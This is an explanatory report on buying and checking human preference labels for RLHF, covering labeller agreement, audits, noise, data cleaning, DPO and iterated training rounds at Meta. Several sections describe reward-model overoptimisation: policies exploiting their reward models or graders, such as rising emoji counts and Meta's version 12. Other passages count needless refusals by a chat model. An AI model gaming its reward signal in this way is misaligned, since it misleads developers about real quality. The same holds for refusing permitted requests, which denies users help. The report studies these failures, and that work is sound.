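Kappa can be low even when labellers often agree, if one label is much more common than the other. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people answered yes-or-no questions about 120 records of AI agents at work. On one question they agreed 74.2% of the time, but each said yes in at least 69% of cases, so chance agreement was about 63% and kappa was only 0.31. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.60. Labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" can have this problem, but preference pairs mostly avoid it if the answers appear in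 random order, because the first answer then wins about half the time.

For graded labels, developers often use a weighted kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On HelpSteer3-Preference's scale from −3 to +3, two labellers who prefer different answers are 2 points apart if both say "slightly better" and 6 points apart if both say "much better". The larger disagreement counts nine times as much (36 against 4). Weighted kappa can therefore be high even if labellers often pick different winners on close pairs.

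### Removing outliers and disputed pairs

HelpSteer3-Preference's weighted kappa of 0.89 is very high for this kind of work, but Wang and colleagues calculated it using only the three closest labels for each pair and leaving out the most disputed pairs. If five people chose between two options by flipping coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three closest labels would show perfect agreement even though the labels contained no information. Selecting labels this way also raised kappa in HelpSteer3-Preference, though by less, since labellers used six grades and many pairs may have had fewer than five labels. The figure therefore measures how consistent the final dataset is, not how often two labellers from the same vendor would agree on new work.

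*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, gives a better idea of the raw agreement. About 1,000 US labellers from Scale AI scored single answers, and the paper reports the weighted kappa at three stages.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 |
| After dropping disputed items | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 |

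The improvements included clearer rules for edge cases, at least two human reviews of every label and the removal of labellers whom the vendor no longer trusted. Three people scored each answer, and two more joined if the scores for helpfulness were more than two points apart. Answers had 3.41 labellers on average, so about a fifth needed the extra two. Only the three closest labels were kept, so we can't tell how much of the rise in agreement came from better labelling. Agreement on coherence stayed low, probably because nearly every answer was coherent. The average score was 3.6 out of 4, which left few real differences for labellers to agree about.

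NVIDIA and its vendor threw away about half of the labels, which roughly doubled the cost of each one they kept. The resulting dataset was good, and a reward model built on Llama 3 70B and trained on it scored 88.8% on RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models. The same model trained on the first HelpSteer dataset, which had one labeller per answer, scored 66.1%. But the answers in the newer dataset also came from stronger and more varied models, and NVIDIA reported no reward model trained on the unfiltered labels, so it is unclear how much the filtering contributed.

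### Audits and pay

In an audit, an expert labels some of the same pairs and checks how often the labeller agrees. Audits work badly for matters of taste. In the model from *How Humans Help LLMs*, the labeller agrees with the expert at a rate of 1/2 + cη/2, where c measures how clear-cut the pairs are and η is the labeller's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If the labeller, when attentive, and the expert each have a 70% chance of preferring answer A, then c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. A fully attentive labeller then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and a half-attentive one 54% of the time. It would take about 1,700 audited labels to tell the two apart as reliably as 25 repeated pairs did.

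Liu and colleagues also calculated a best case, in which the auditor knows exactly how people in general would split on every pair. Even then, the auditor had to inspect 100 to 500 labels per person to detect low effort on three of the four datasets. The fourth needed far fewer because its pairs had clear winners. A labeller might produce 1,000 labels a week, so inspecting that many every week would be too expensive, and a developer who could afford it might as well have the experts do the labelling. Audits are more useful for finding out what is going wrong. An expert who reads 50 labels along with the labellers' reasons can notice that people are rewarding length or misunderstanding a rule, which an agreement score would not show.

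The results of these checks can also determine pay. The simplest scheme gives a bonus to everyone who passes a threshold, but labellers who know they are well above it can reduce their effort until they only just pass. Liu and colleagues compared this with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. They proved that, when n labels are checked, the developer's loss from not seeing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n with steadily rising pay, but only 1/√(n log n) with a pass-or-fail bonus. Raising the number of checks from 25 to 100 would cut the loss to about 25% of its original size with rising pay and about 42% with the bonus. The proof assumes that labellers work out their own interest precisely. The Prolific trial offers no evidence on this point, because everyone in it could earn the same bonus.

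### Rushed and dishonest work

Checks on individual labellers can't fix a job that makes good work impossible. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. More than half of those given estimated times for their tasks said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Median pay was $15 an hour, and two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, usually without pay.

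A union has an interest in findings like these, and the survey covers many kinds of data work, so it can't show how common rushed preference labels are at any one vendor. But it is a reason to ask every vendor how long labellers get for each task. The labellers who compared long answers for CH-Wang and colleagues took about seven minutes per pair. If a vendor allows one minute for similar material, labellers are probably not reading the answers.

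Some labellers also cheat. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit post by someone who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a labelling platform, and wrote that "People tried to cheat and scam the system". One anonymous post can't show how often this happens. Bans on using language models, like NVIDIA's for HelpSteer3-Preference, are hard to enforce when people work at home. Labellers who use a chatbot tend to pass golden questions and answer repeated questions consistently, so these checks often miss them. Better signs of cheating are labels made in a few seconds, written reasons that sound alike across many pairs, and labels that agree with a popular chatbot much more often than other people's do.

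### How noise hides progress

Noise in the labels used for testing makes improvement hard to see. Suppose a reward model is right about a share a of pairs, and a share f of the test labels are wrong at random. The reward model gets credit when it and the label are both right or both wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a reward model whose true accuracy rises from 70% to 80% appears to improve from 60% to 65% when measured against them. A perfect reward model would score only 75%.

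Detecting the smaller difference also takes a much larger test. A developer needs about 290 test pairs for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 80% at the usual standard of statistical significance, and about 1,470 to detect the difference between 60% and 65%. A larger test makes the result more precise, but the measured improvement is still only half the real one.

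### Meta's agreement experiment

In Meta's chat-character project, Nie and colleagues tested how much label noise matters for training and for measurement. They took pairs of answers from real users' conversations and had three people independently choose the more engaging answer in each pair. From these labels they built three training sets. The first contained only the pairs on which all three people agreed. The second contained every pair with all three labels, even when they conflicted. The third contained every pair once, with one of its three labels picked at random.

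They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. One scores each answer separately, and the other compares the two answers and picks the better one. They then tested the models on separate pairs, first using one randomly chosen label per pair and then using only the pairs on which all labellers agreed.

| Training data | Separate scores, one random label | Separate scores, unanimous pairs | Direct comparison, one random label | Direct comparison, unanimous pairs |
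|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The models that score answers separately showed almost no improvement on the single-label test, but improved by about four points on unanimous pairs. A team with only single-label test data could have concluded that its new labels were useless.

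Models trained on one random label per pair did about as well as those trained only on unanimous pairs, and the small gaps between them are probably due to chance. Unanimous labels are also expensive. If three labellers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, they all agree on only 37% of pairs, so a developer pays for about eight labels to get one unanimous pair. The agreed label is right 93% of the time.

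Noise did less damage to training than to testing because random mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, and a quarter of the labels then flip at random. A still wins 65% of the time. Its lead in Bradley–Terry scores falls from 1.39 to 0.62, but a model that sees thousands of similar pairs can still learn that people prefer A. In a test, every wrong label counts against a model that was right.

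A practical approach is to buy one label per pair for most of the training data and three or more per pair for a smaller test set. But a test set of only unanimous pairs can't measure how a model handles pairs where the better response is less clear, because unanimous pairs are easier than average.

The training result might not hold elsewhere, for several reasons. Mistakes don't cancel if labellers share them. If most people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, more labels will teach that preference more firmly. Errors are also less likely to cancel in a small dataset. Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement, since their labels covered only how engaging an answer was. For image generation, they required high agreement on whether a picture suited that moment in the conversation and on the quality of the description sent to the image generator.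 Meta also compared reward models here and didn't train a policy on each set.

### Cleaning HH-RLHF

Evidence from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's noisy 2022 dataset, suggests that cleaning the training data can improve the policy. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 four times which answer in each pair was better, then sorted the pairs by its choices.

| GPT-4's verdict | Training pairs | Share |
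|---|---|---|
| Same choice as the crowd worker at least three times | 51,714 | 67.8% |
| Opposite choice at least three times | 20,938 | 27.5% |
| Two choices each way ("vague") | 2,368 | 3.1% |
| Chosen answer is toxic | 634 | 0.8% |
| Both answers are identical | 548 | 0.7% |
| One answer is empty | 54 | 0.1% |

They kept only the pairs on which GPT-4 gave a clear verdict, and replaced the original labels with GPT-4's. In the test pairs that Anthropic had collected from its later models, GPT-4 contradicted the crowd workers on 45% of the pairs with a clear verdict, compared with 24% in the basic helpfulness set. The later models' answers were probably closer in quality and so harder to tell apart.

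DPO worked better on the cleaned data. On a test set that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, the trained policy's average score from a separate reward model, Starling-34B, rose from −10.1 to −9.4 for Pythia-2.8B and from −9.3 to −9.0 for LLaMA-7B. But Starling-34B was trained on data that GPT-4 generated, so it would naturally give higher scores to a policy trained on GPT-4's choices, whether or not people liked the answers more.

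The relabelling is also flawed because the published prompt always put the crowd worker's choice first. Language models can favour an answer because of its position, and asking GPT-4 four times in the same order wouldn't reveal that. The 27.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 disagreed with the crowd workers, and an unknown share of those disagreements are GPT-4's mistakes.

### Removing suspect pairs or reversing their labels

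*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automatic methods for cleaning preference data. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with SFT and DPO on the original and cleaned versions of four datasets, then had a separate reward model score the trained models' answers. The most reliable method used a committee of six public reward models and treated a pair as suspect if more than half of them scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one.

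| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect pairs helped on every dataset, but reversing their labels did harm on three of the four. When Yeh and Li read 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, they found that the prompt was often the problem. Some users had just said hello, asked something vague or requested product descriptions without giving any details. The models gave generic or made-up answers to these prompts, and neither answer deserved to be preferred.

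Cleaning helped much less on data that people had already checked carefully. Eight of the 13 methods raised the score on HH-RLHF, but eight lowered it on HelpSteer2. When Yeh and Li repeated the committee method with four other base models, all four improved on HH-RLHF, but on HelpSteer2 three got slightly worse and one stayed the same. Reward models did both the cleaning and the scoring, so these results may overstate the benefit, although GPT-4o's comparisons were consistent with the scores for the main model. A developer with carefully collected labels should test a cleaning method on a small scale before applying it to all of them.

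### Why DPO may need cleaner labels

A reward model trained on noisy labels scores new answers, whereas DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. DPO's loss on a pair keeps falling as the policy favours the chosen answer more strongly over the rejected one, so training can keep pushing the policy towards an answer that someone chose by mistake.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) tested this with labels they knew were noisy. They trained a very simple classifier on 500 human labels from HH-RLHF, with a language model's internal activations as input, and used it to label up to 50,000 pairs. Its labels matched the original ones only 57–62% of the time. They then trained five models on these labels, using DPO and three alternatives, and had an LLM judge compare each one with a copy trained by the same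 method on the original labels.

| Training method | Comparisons that the noisy-label model won or tied |
|---|---|
| DPO | 33–39% |
| CPO, a variant of DPO | 39–69% |
| KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad | 48–60% |
| IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers | 55–94% |

DPO suffered most from the noisy labels. IPO's results were better with the noisy labels than with the originals, which shouldn't happen with labels this noisy. Some of the models also produced garbled text, so training with IPO on the original labels may have gone wrong.

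Other results support the comparison with KTO better than the one with IPO. *SeaPO* (2025) also found DPO more sensitive than KTO to poor pairs, including some in which both answers might be correct. When Yeh and Li removed suspect pairs from HH-RLHF, the score rose by 1.29 with DPO, 0.93 with IPO and 0.36 with KTO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the score rose more with IPO than with DPO.

Label smoothing is a cheap remedy. It treats every label as having a probability ε of being wrong:

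loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(gap) − ε log σ(−gap)

This loss is lowest at a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 when ε is 0.1 and 0.4 when ε is 0.4, so training no longer pushes the gap to grow without limit. In Galatolo and Beloucif's test on their smallest model, setting ε to 0.4 cut the noisy-label model's defeats from 63% to 33%. Most of the change came from extra ties, as wins rose only from 17% to 25%. A developer who uses DPO therefore has more reason than Meta did to pay for cleaner labels, or at least to try smoothing.

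### Telling error from real disagreement

All these methods can mistake an honest minority view for an error. *PLC-DPO* (2026) separates labels that mark the worse answer as better from pairs in which neither answer is clearly better. Reversing the label makes sense only in the first case, but the paper's survey of earlier methods finds that most treat the two alike.

Repeated pairs help to distinguish them. Suppose labellers match their own earlier labels 90% of the time but match one another only 70% of the time. If lapses were the only problem, two people would also match 90% of the time. When their underlying views differ, they match only 10% of the time, through lapses. Overall agreement of 70% then means that their views differ on a quarter of the pairs:

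0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), labellers who saw some questions twice gave the same answer 82% of the time. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.69 between a labeller's first and second answers and 0.59 between different labellers. Labellers were nearly as inconsistent with themselves as with each other, so much of their disagreement was probably error rather than difference of opinion.

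Unclear instructions also cause disagreement, because two people can each consistently apply a different reading of the same rule. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the two people judging AI agents agreed 65% of the time on one question before they met to settle the criteria, and 74% afterwards. The researchers had decided in advance to hold only one meeting. This was a sensible precaution, because people who keep discussing cases until they agree may only be learning to copy each other.

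If labellers still disagree after that, and their written reasons show that they understood the task, the developer should usually keep their labels. Using one random label per pair, as Meta did in its experiment, preserves the split of opinion across many similar pairs at no extra cost.

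## Retraining in repeated rounds

After checking a batch of labels, the developer retrains the model and then decides whether to buy another batch. Another batch may be worth buying because the improved model makes new mistakes, which the old labels don't cover. But every batch costs money, and two answers from a good model are often about equally good. Meta's models kept improving over long series of rounds, but its engineers changed many other things between rounds. Smaller experiments have used simulated or AI labels to try to isolate the effect of the rounds.

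### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Llama 2's weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the fourteenth, because Meta kept adding labellers and they worked faster with practice. The last three batches make up 45% of the total. Meta trained five chat versions on these labels, using only rejection sampling up to the fourth and then adding PPO.

Touvron and colleagues set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test the reward model's progress. Accuracy was still rising when the last batch arrived. The final reward model for helpfulness matched the labeller's choice 63.2% of the time overall. It agreed with the labeller 80.7% of the time on pairs where the labeller had called one answer "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time where the labeller had called it "negligibly better" or was unsure.

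These near-ties became much more common from batch to batch, while clear preferences became rarer. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the chat model's improvement, since labellers increasingly had to choose between two good answers. But Meta also asked labellers to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, and the average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens, which probably made the comparisons harder too.

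The measured progress of Llama 2's chat model depended on the judge. Meta's reward models rated it above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. Meta had also used those reward models in training, so they may have favoured its answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version had a smaller lead, and its win rate was just above 60%. Human judges preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, so it won 53% of the comparisons that had a winner. The tests used different prompts, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that part of the apparent gain came from fitting the reward model.

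Safety testing gives separate evidence of progress. Meta had people try to provoke harmful answers from successive models and counted how many successful prompts each person wrote per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining.

The third version was also worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta trained each version afresh from the base model, so the decline probably came from the training data. The third version's rejection-sampling data came only from the second version's answers, so the third version had little chance to learn anything those answers rarely contained. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues say this solved the problem, but give no figures.

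*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six similar rounds. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference labels collected so far, but for DPO it used mainly the latest batches, which were closest to the current policy. Labellers could also edit the answer they preferred, or tell the model how to improve it, which added a third, better answer to the ranking. Meta made the prompts more complex as the model improved.

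Meta trained both the reward model and the policy only on pairs in which the labeller had called one answer "better" or "significantly better". This makes later rounds more expensive. If a label costs $0.50 and 60% of pairs have a clear enough winner, each usable label costs $0.83. If better models reduce that share to 40%, the cost rises to $1.25.

Meta also found that training the largest Llama 3 model on code it had written itself didn't help and could make it worse. The approach worked once Meta ran the programs and used the results to find and correct mistakes. Human labels can supply this kind of outside information where no program can check the answer.

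### One cycle of CharacterFlywheel

Meta's chat-character project went through seven versions before its public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025. A cycle in the later period worked roughly like this:

1. Meta collects conversations with the current model from testers inside the company and from users. Software removes unsafe or identifying material and near-duplicates, then balances the rest. No character can supply more than 3% of the conversations, for example.
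2. Labellers read a conversation and choose the more engaging of two replies, or chat with the character themselves and choose after every turn. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. In separate sessions they mildly provoke the character to see whether it stays in role.
3. Engineers train new reward models on all the preference labels so far.
4. Engineers use rejection sampling on recent user prompts to collect training replies, and keep a reply only if its reward-model score is high enough.
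5. Starting again from Llama 3.1 70B, engineers run SFT on these replies and other data. They then use a little DPO to fix urgent problems of safety and style, and finish with reinforcement learning against the reward model.
6. The new model goes through benchmarks and automatic checks for known faults, followed by a week-long test on users.

As with Llama 2, then, each version starts from an existing model, and the rounds build on one another mainly through the data.

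### Gains in engagement

Before the launch, people compared each version with the one before it and preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. These small gains added up, and the project's win rate against GPT-4o, judged by people, rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. On the Bradley–Terry scale, four successive steps of about 52.3% each would produce that rise.

The reward models gave the new versions higher win rates, between 53.6% and 57.6%, so they overstated the improvement even when training was going well.

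After the launch, Nie and colleagues could measure users' behaviour with A/B tests, which compare randomly chosen groups of users. In each test, Meta typically gave the new model to 10% of its traffic and the current model to another 10%. Breadth of engagement is the average share of periods during the test week in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the total amount of engagement divided by the number of users who engaged. Results are percentage changes relative to the current model, so an 8.8% gain in breadth would raise an average of 20% to about 21.8%.

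Seven of the eight releases beat the current model. Among those seven, version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. A week is too short to show whether these gains lasted, since some users may simply have enjoyed a change.

### Reward models and new batches

Nie and colleagues also tested how long a reward model stays useful. They trained one each time a new batch of labels arrived, using all the labels up to that date, and tested it on four batches from late 2024. These are the results for labellers who judged existing conversations:

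| Training labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model was right on 72.5% of pairs from its own batch but only 56–58% of pairs from later ones. Retraining with each new batch brought accuracy back above 72% without reducing it much on older batches. Accuracy was lower for labels from live chats, where the September model scored 60.8% on its own batch and 50.0–51.3% on later ones, no better than guessing.

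This supports buying labels in rounds, but the pattern doesn't quite fit a policy drifting steadily away from the old data. The September model lost about 15 points in October and then stayed level, whereas steady drift should have made it do worse with each new batch. Each batch may have had its own mix of characters, topics or labelling habits, and a reward model could do well on its own batch partly by learning details that don't recur. Nie and colleagues similarly conclude that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. They say the batches could be combined without conflict because their instructions to labellers were consistent.

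They also tested whether recent prompts help by training two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and one on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on depth of engagement and 1.6% higher on breadth.

This is the project's cleanest result because the two copies started from the same point and differed in their prompts. But it shows the value of recent conversations, not of recent human labels. A prompt here includes the conversation so far, so an old prompt contains an old model's replies, and the policy tends to copy their style. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which they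 attribute to emojis in the earlier turns.

### Overoptimisation and version 12

A reward model can be accurate on the answers it has seen and badly wrong about more extreme ones. Suppose that adding n emojis to a reply changes its real quality by 0.3n − 0.05n². The first emoji adds 0.25 and the second another 0.15. Quality peaks at three emojis, and six are no better than none. If labellers have only compared replies with zero, one or two emojis, a reward model that fits a straight line estimates that each emoji is worth about 0.2. It then adds 2 points to the score of a reply with ten emojis, although they lower its real quality by 2 points. Training against this reward model can therefore keep raising the score by adding emojis after the third, while real quality falls.

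Another round of labels can correct this mistake, because labellers now see replies with six or ten emojis and reject them. But the correction comes only after the policy has gone wrong, so the developer has to notice the problem before release.

Version 12 of the chat-character model was overoptimised in this way. On user traffic, its reward-model win rate over the previous version was 70.7%, while successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. On internal traffic, its win rate was only 43.7%, so the old version did better there. In the A/B test, breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The fall in depth is unlikely to be the harmless result of many casual users joining and lowering the average, because breadth barely changed.

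Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had moved into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60%, with a limit of 65% (70% in a later passage of the same report). If the lead in Bradley–Terry score were the same in every comparison, it would be 0.41 at a win rate of 60%, 0.62 at 65% and 0.88 at version 12's 70.7%, which is about twice the lead at the 60% target.

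Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and engagement rose again, but this is weak evidence for setting it at exactly 65%. Meta based the limit on one failure among eight releases, and it made other changes after that failure. Emoji use had jumped in versions 11 and 12, so engineers changed the labellers' instructions and the training data to reduce it. They also decided against using models of user behaviour as a direct target for reinforcement learning. A conflict between the two win rates is probably a more useful warning for other developers than the 65% limit, since a different reward model could become unreliable earlier or later.

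Llama 2's team had used a similar safeguard, checking new versions against a second reward model trained on a mixture of public datasets. They saw no sign that the two reward models were diverging. A developer without millions of users can do this cheaply, but people still need to compare the answers, because both reward models may make the same mistake.

### Lost abilities and corrected faults

Version 7 of the chat-character model scored lower than the Llama 3 70B baseline on all eight benchmarks that Nie and colleagues compared. The losses were largest in mathematics and coding:

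| Benchmark | Llama 3 70B baseline | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.0 | 50.5 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 86.0 | 66.6 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 46.7 | 39.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| GSM8K (school-level mathematics) | 95.1 | 92.3 |

This happened even though Meta mixed some of Llama 3.1's own training data into each round to protect such skills. The losses look more like an effect of training the model for social chat, and probably weren't mainly caused by the repetition, since most benchmark scores held steady or improved between versions 2 and 7, although the MBPP score fell. A single round might also have produced them. A developer who wants a general assistant should still compare every version with the original model as well as the previous version, because a series of small losses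 can otherwise go unnoticed.

Repeated rounds were good at correcting faults that labellers could name. An LLM judge checked how often the model broke its character's instructions while testers mildly provoked it:

| Version | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that broke instructions | 26.6% | 22.6% | 17.9% | 22.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 5.8% |

Labellers had been marking these violations and rewriting the replies, so their work probably contributed, though the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Needless refusals in users' conversations also fell from over 20% to under 5% across the project, although they rose in some of the middle versions. When users wrote in Hindi, the model often replied in English. Meta collected examples of this failure and extra preference pairs to correct the reward model's bias towards English, and the failure rate on a set of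 hard cases fell from 75% to 1.5%.

These faults are easier to reduce than replies are to make more enjoyable, because labellers can recognise a fault and a later test can count it. Progress was still uneven, with a rise in version 5, so one bad round doesn't mean the next will be worse.

### What else changed between rounds

It would be a mistake to credit all of the engagement gains to human labels. Several other changes had measurable effects of their own:

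| Change | Effect on breadth | Effect on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Recent prompts instead of older ones | +1.6% | +10.6% |
| GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to each prompt, instead of online DPO | +1.5% | Not given |
| Images when the user asks for them (version 9) | +1.7% | Not given |
| Images that the model offers unprompted (version 10, with other improvements) | +2.1% | Not given |

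Each of these effects on breadth is smaller than the full gains of versions 11 and 14, so they don't explain all of the improvement. But none of the tests isolates the effect of the newest human labels. To measure it, Meta could have trained two copies of a version with the same prompts, algorithm and features, and used the new labels for only one. Users' conversations and behaviour also supplied training data after the launch, and Nie and colleagues say the long-term growth in engagement wasn't entirely due to new models.

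Engagement also isn't the same as benefit to users, since even a habit someone would rather break counts as a success in the A/B tests. Labellers chose the more engaging reply and users then engaged more, as Meta intended. This is some reason to think labelling for accuracy or good advice could improve those qualities too, but the improvements would be harder to confirm because they wouldn't show up in user activity.

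### Experiments on the effect of rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy that was a small open model with 410 million parameters. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human labeller, so they could measure "real" quality exactly. In each round, this model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. A much smaller reward model learned from those labels, and PPO then trained the policy against the smaller model. The researchers repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

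In the first round, the policy's real quality rose, then collapsed as training continued. The collapse came when the policy's drift from its starting point, measured as the average of log(π/π₀), reached about 200. PPO's penalty term limits this drift. In later rounds, quality stayed positive even at that level of drift, because the reward model had learned from answers closer to those the policy was now giving.

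One version of the experiment nearly isolates the effect of repeating rounds. Each reward model learned from only the latest 1,000 pairs, and each policy started again from the SFT model. The fourth round therefore had no more labels than the first and no better starting point, but its labelled answers came from a more recent policy. It produced a much better policy than the first round did, which is good evidence that labelling fresh answers helps beyond adding more labels. The gains shrank with each round, and most methods levelled off after the third.

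This result comes from very small models and a simulated labeller that made no errors from fatigue or misreading. It also doesn't show how four rounds of 1,000 labels compare with one round of 4,000, which a developer would want to know. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with a model that handles images as well as text. It split one preference dataset into three parts and trained the model on them in sequence. The average benchmark score was 61.01, higher than with a single stage of training. The labels came from rubrics, so this doesn't test human judgement either.

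In other experiments, too, early rounds generally helped most. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used up to six rounds of DPO to train a model to describe another model's internal activations in words. Gains were large in the first few rounds and smaller later, so the researchers stopped when improvement became small and kept the version with the best validation score. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports consistent improvement with more rounds, but its experiments used an automated judge that could label any new answer. The paper also notes that training on new answers isn't necessarily better when a developer has only a fixed set of human labels, because a reward model must then judge the new answers in place of the human labellers.

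Part of the benefit may also come from having a separate reward model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with three rounds that used a Bradley–Terry reward model, starting both from the same SFT model. The separate reward model matched the true preference probabilities better than the implicit one inside DPO, which could explain some of the gap. A developer who moves from one pass of DPO to several rounds with a reward model is therefore making two changes, and could test the reward model first without buying another batch.

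### Updating the judge

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied how to use a small amount of expert feedback in each round. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. In place of a human expert, a stronger Claude model wrote detailed criticism of an answer and then scored it.

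During training, a weaker model graded the policy's answers in place of the expert, and the researchers used fresh expert feedback to update this grader between rounds. They measured success as a share of the improvement from training on the expert's own scores throughout, which took up to about 100,000 expert judgements.

| How the grader changed | Share of improvement, Qwen3-8B | Share of improvement, Haiku 4.5 |
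|---|---|---|
| No updates | 8% | 39% |
| A new rubric in its instructions each round | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Fine-tuning on 3,000 expert judgements, then 1,500 more per round | About 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on a larger set (20,000 then 10,000 per round for Qwen, 6,000 then 3,000 for Haiku) | 100% | 100% |

New rubrics helped Qwen in the first round but little after that, and for Haiku they worked no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Fine-tuning the grader was far more effective. Ye and Benton suggest that once the policy has learned to exploit a grader, the grader's judgement becomes harder to correct by changing its instructions.

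When the researchers trained a grader for Qwen on the expert's scores alone, the policy began to overoptimise within 200 steps in every round, even though each update had made the grader more accurate. The policy trained much longer without overoptimising when the grader learned from the expert's full written criticism. If the same is true of human feedback, asking labellers to explain their choices could reduce the number of rounds a developer needs. However, several thousand careful critiques would be expensive to buy from people, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

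### What to keep from one round to the next

A developer also has to decide which labels and which version of the model to keep for the next round. Wolf and colleagues found that pooling the labels from all rounds worked best for the reward model, which supports what Meta did with Llama 3. Averaging the reward models from different rounds, or averaging their scores, worked less well than pooling when the reward models were small, but the gap was smaller with larger ones.

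Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of starting the next policy. Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, because its answers had become too uniform for training to find better ones. Starting from a blend of older and newer parameters brought steady improvement on average but couldn't fix the worst cases. They note that restarting gives up whatever longer training might have achieved.

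*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gives another reason to restart. It tested whether repeated DPO would strengthen a personality trait, such as dislike of people, in Qwen3-4B. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait did not grow. This is reassuring for developers worried that a harmless quirk will get worse with every round, although each cycle used at most 160 preference pairs.

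Three or four rounds seems a reasonable plan for most developers, who can decide whether to continue by comparing the newest version with the previous one. Llama 2's team did this at almost no extra cost by including answers from both versions in the next batch for labellers. The comparison needs many labels because the gain from one round can be small. If people truly prefer the new version 52.5% of the time, about 3,100 labels give an 80% chance of detecting it. If they prefer it 51% of the time, the same chance requires nearly 20,000. At $0.50 per label, confirming the smaller gain would cost about $10,000, which may be more than the gain is worth.

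## Using feedback from the model's own users

A developer with a public chatbot can also collect judgements from its users at almost no cost. Users rate answers, complain about them, ask for new ones or leave. They are reacting to the current model's answers to their own requests, so the developer gets on-policy data without ordering another batch of labels. The main difficulty is inferring the quality of an answer from a user's reaction to it.

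### From reactions to labels

| What the user does | Label the developer can derive | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a thumbs up, thumbs down or heart | A good or bad mark on one answer | Politeness, or a view of the whole conversation |
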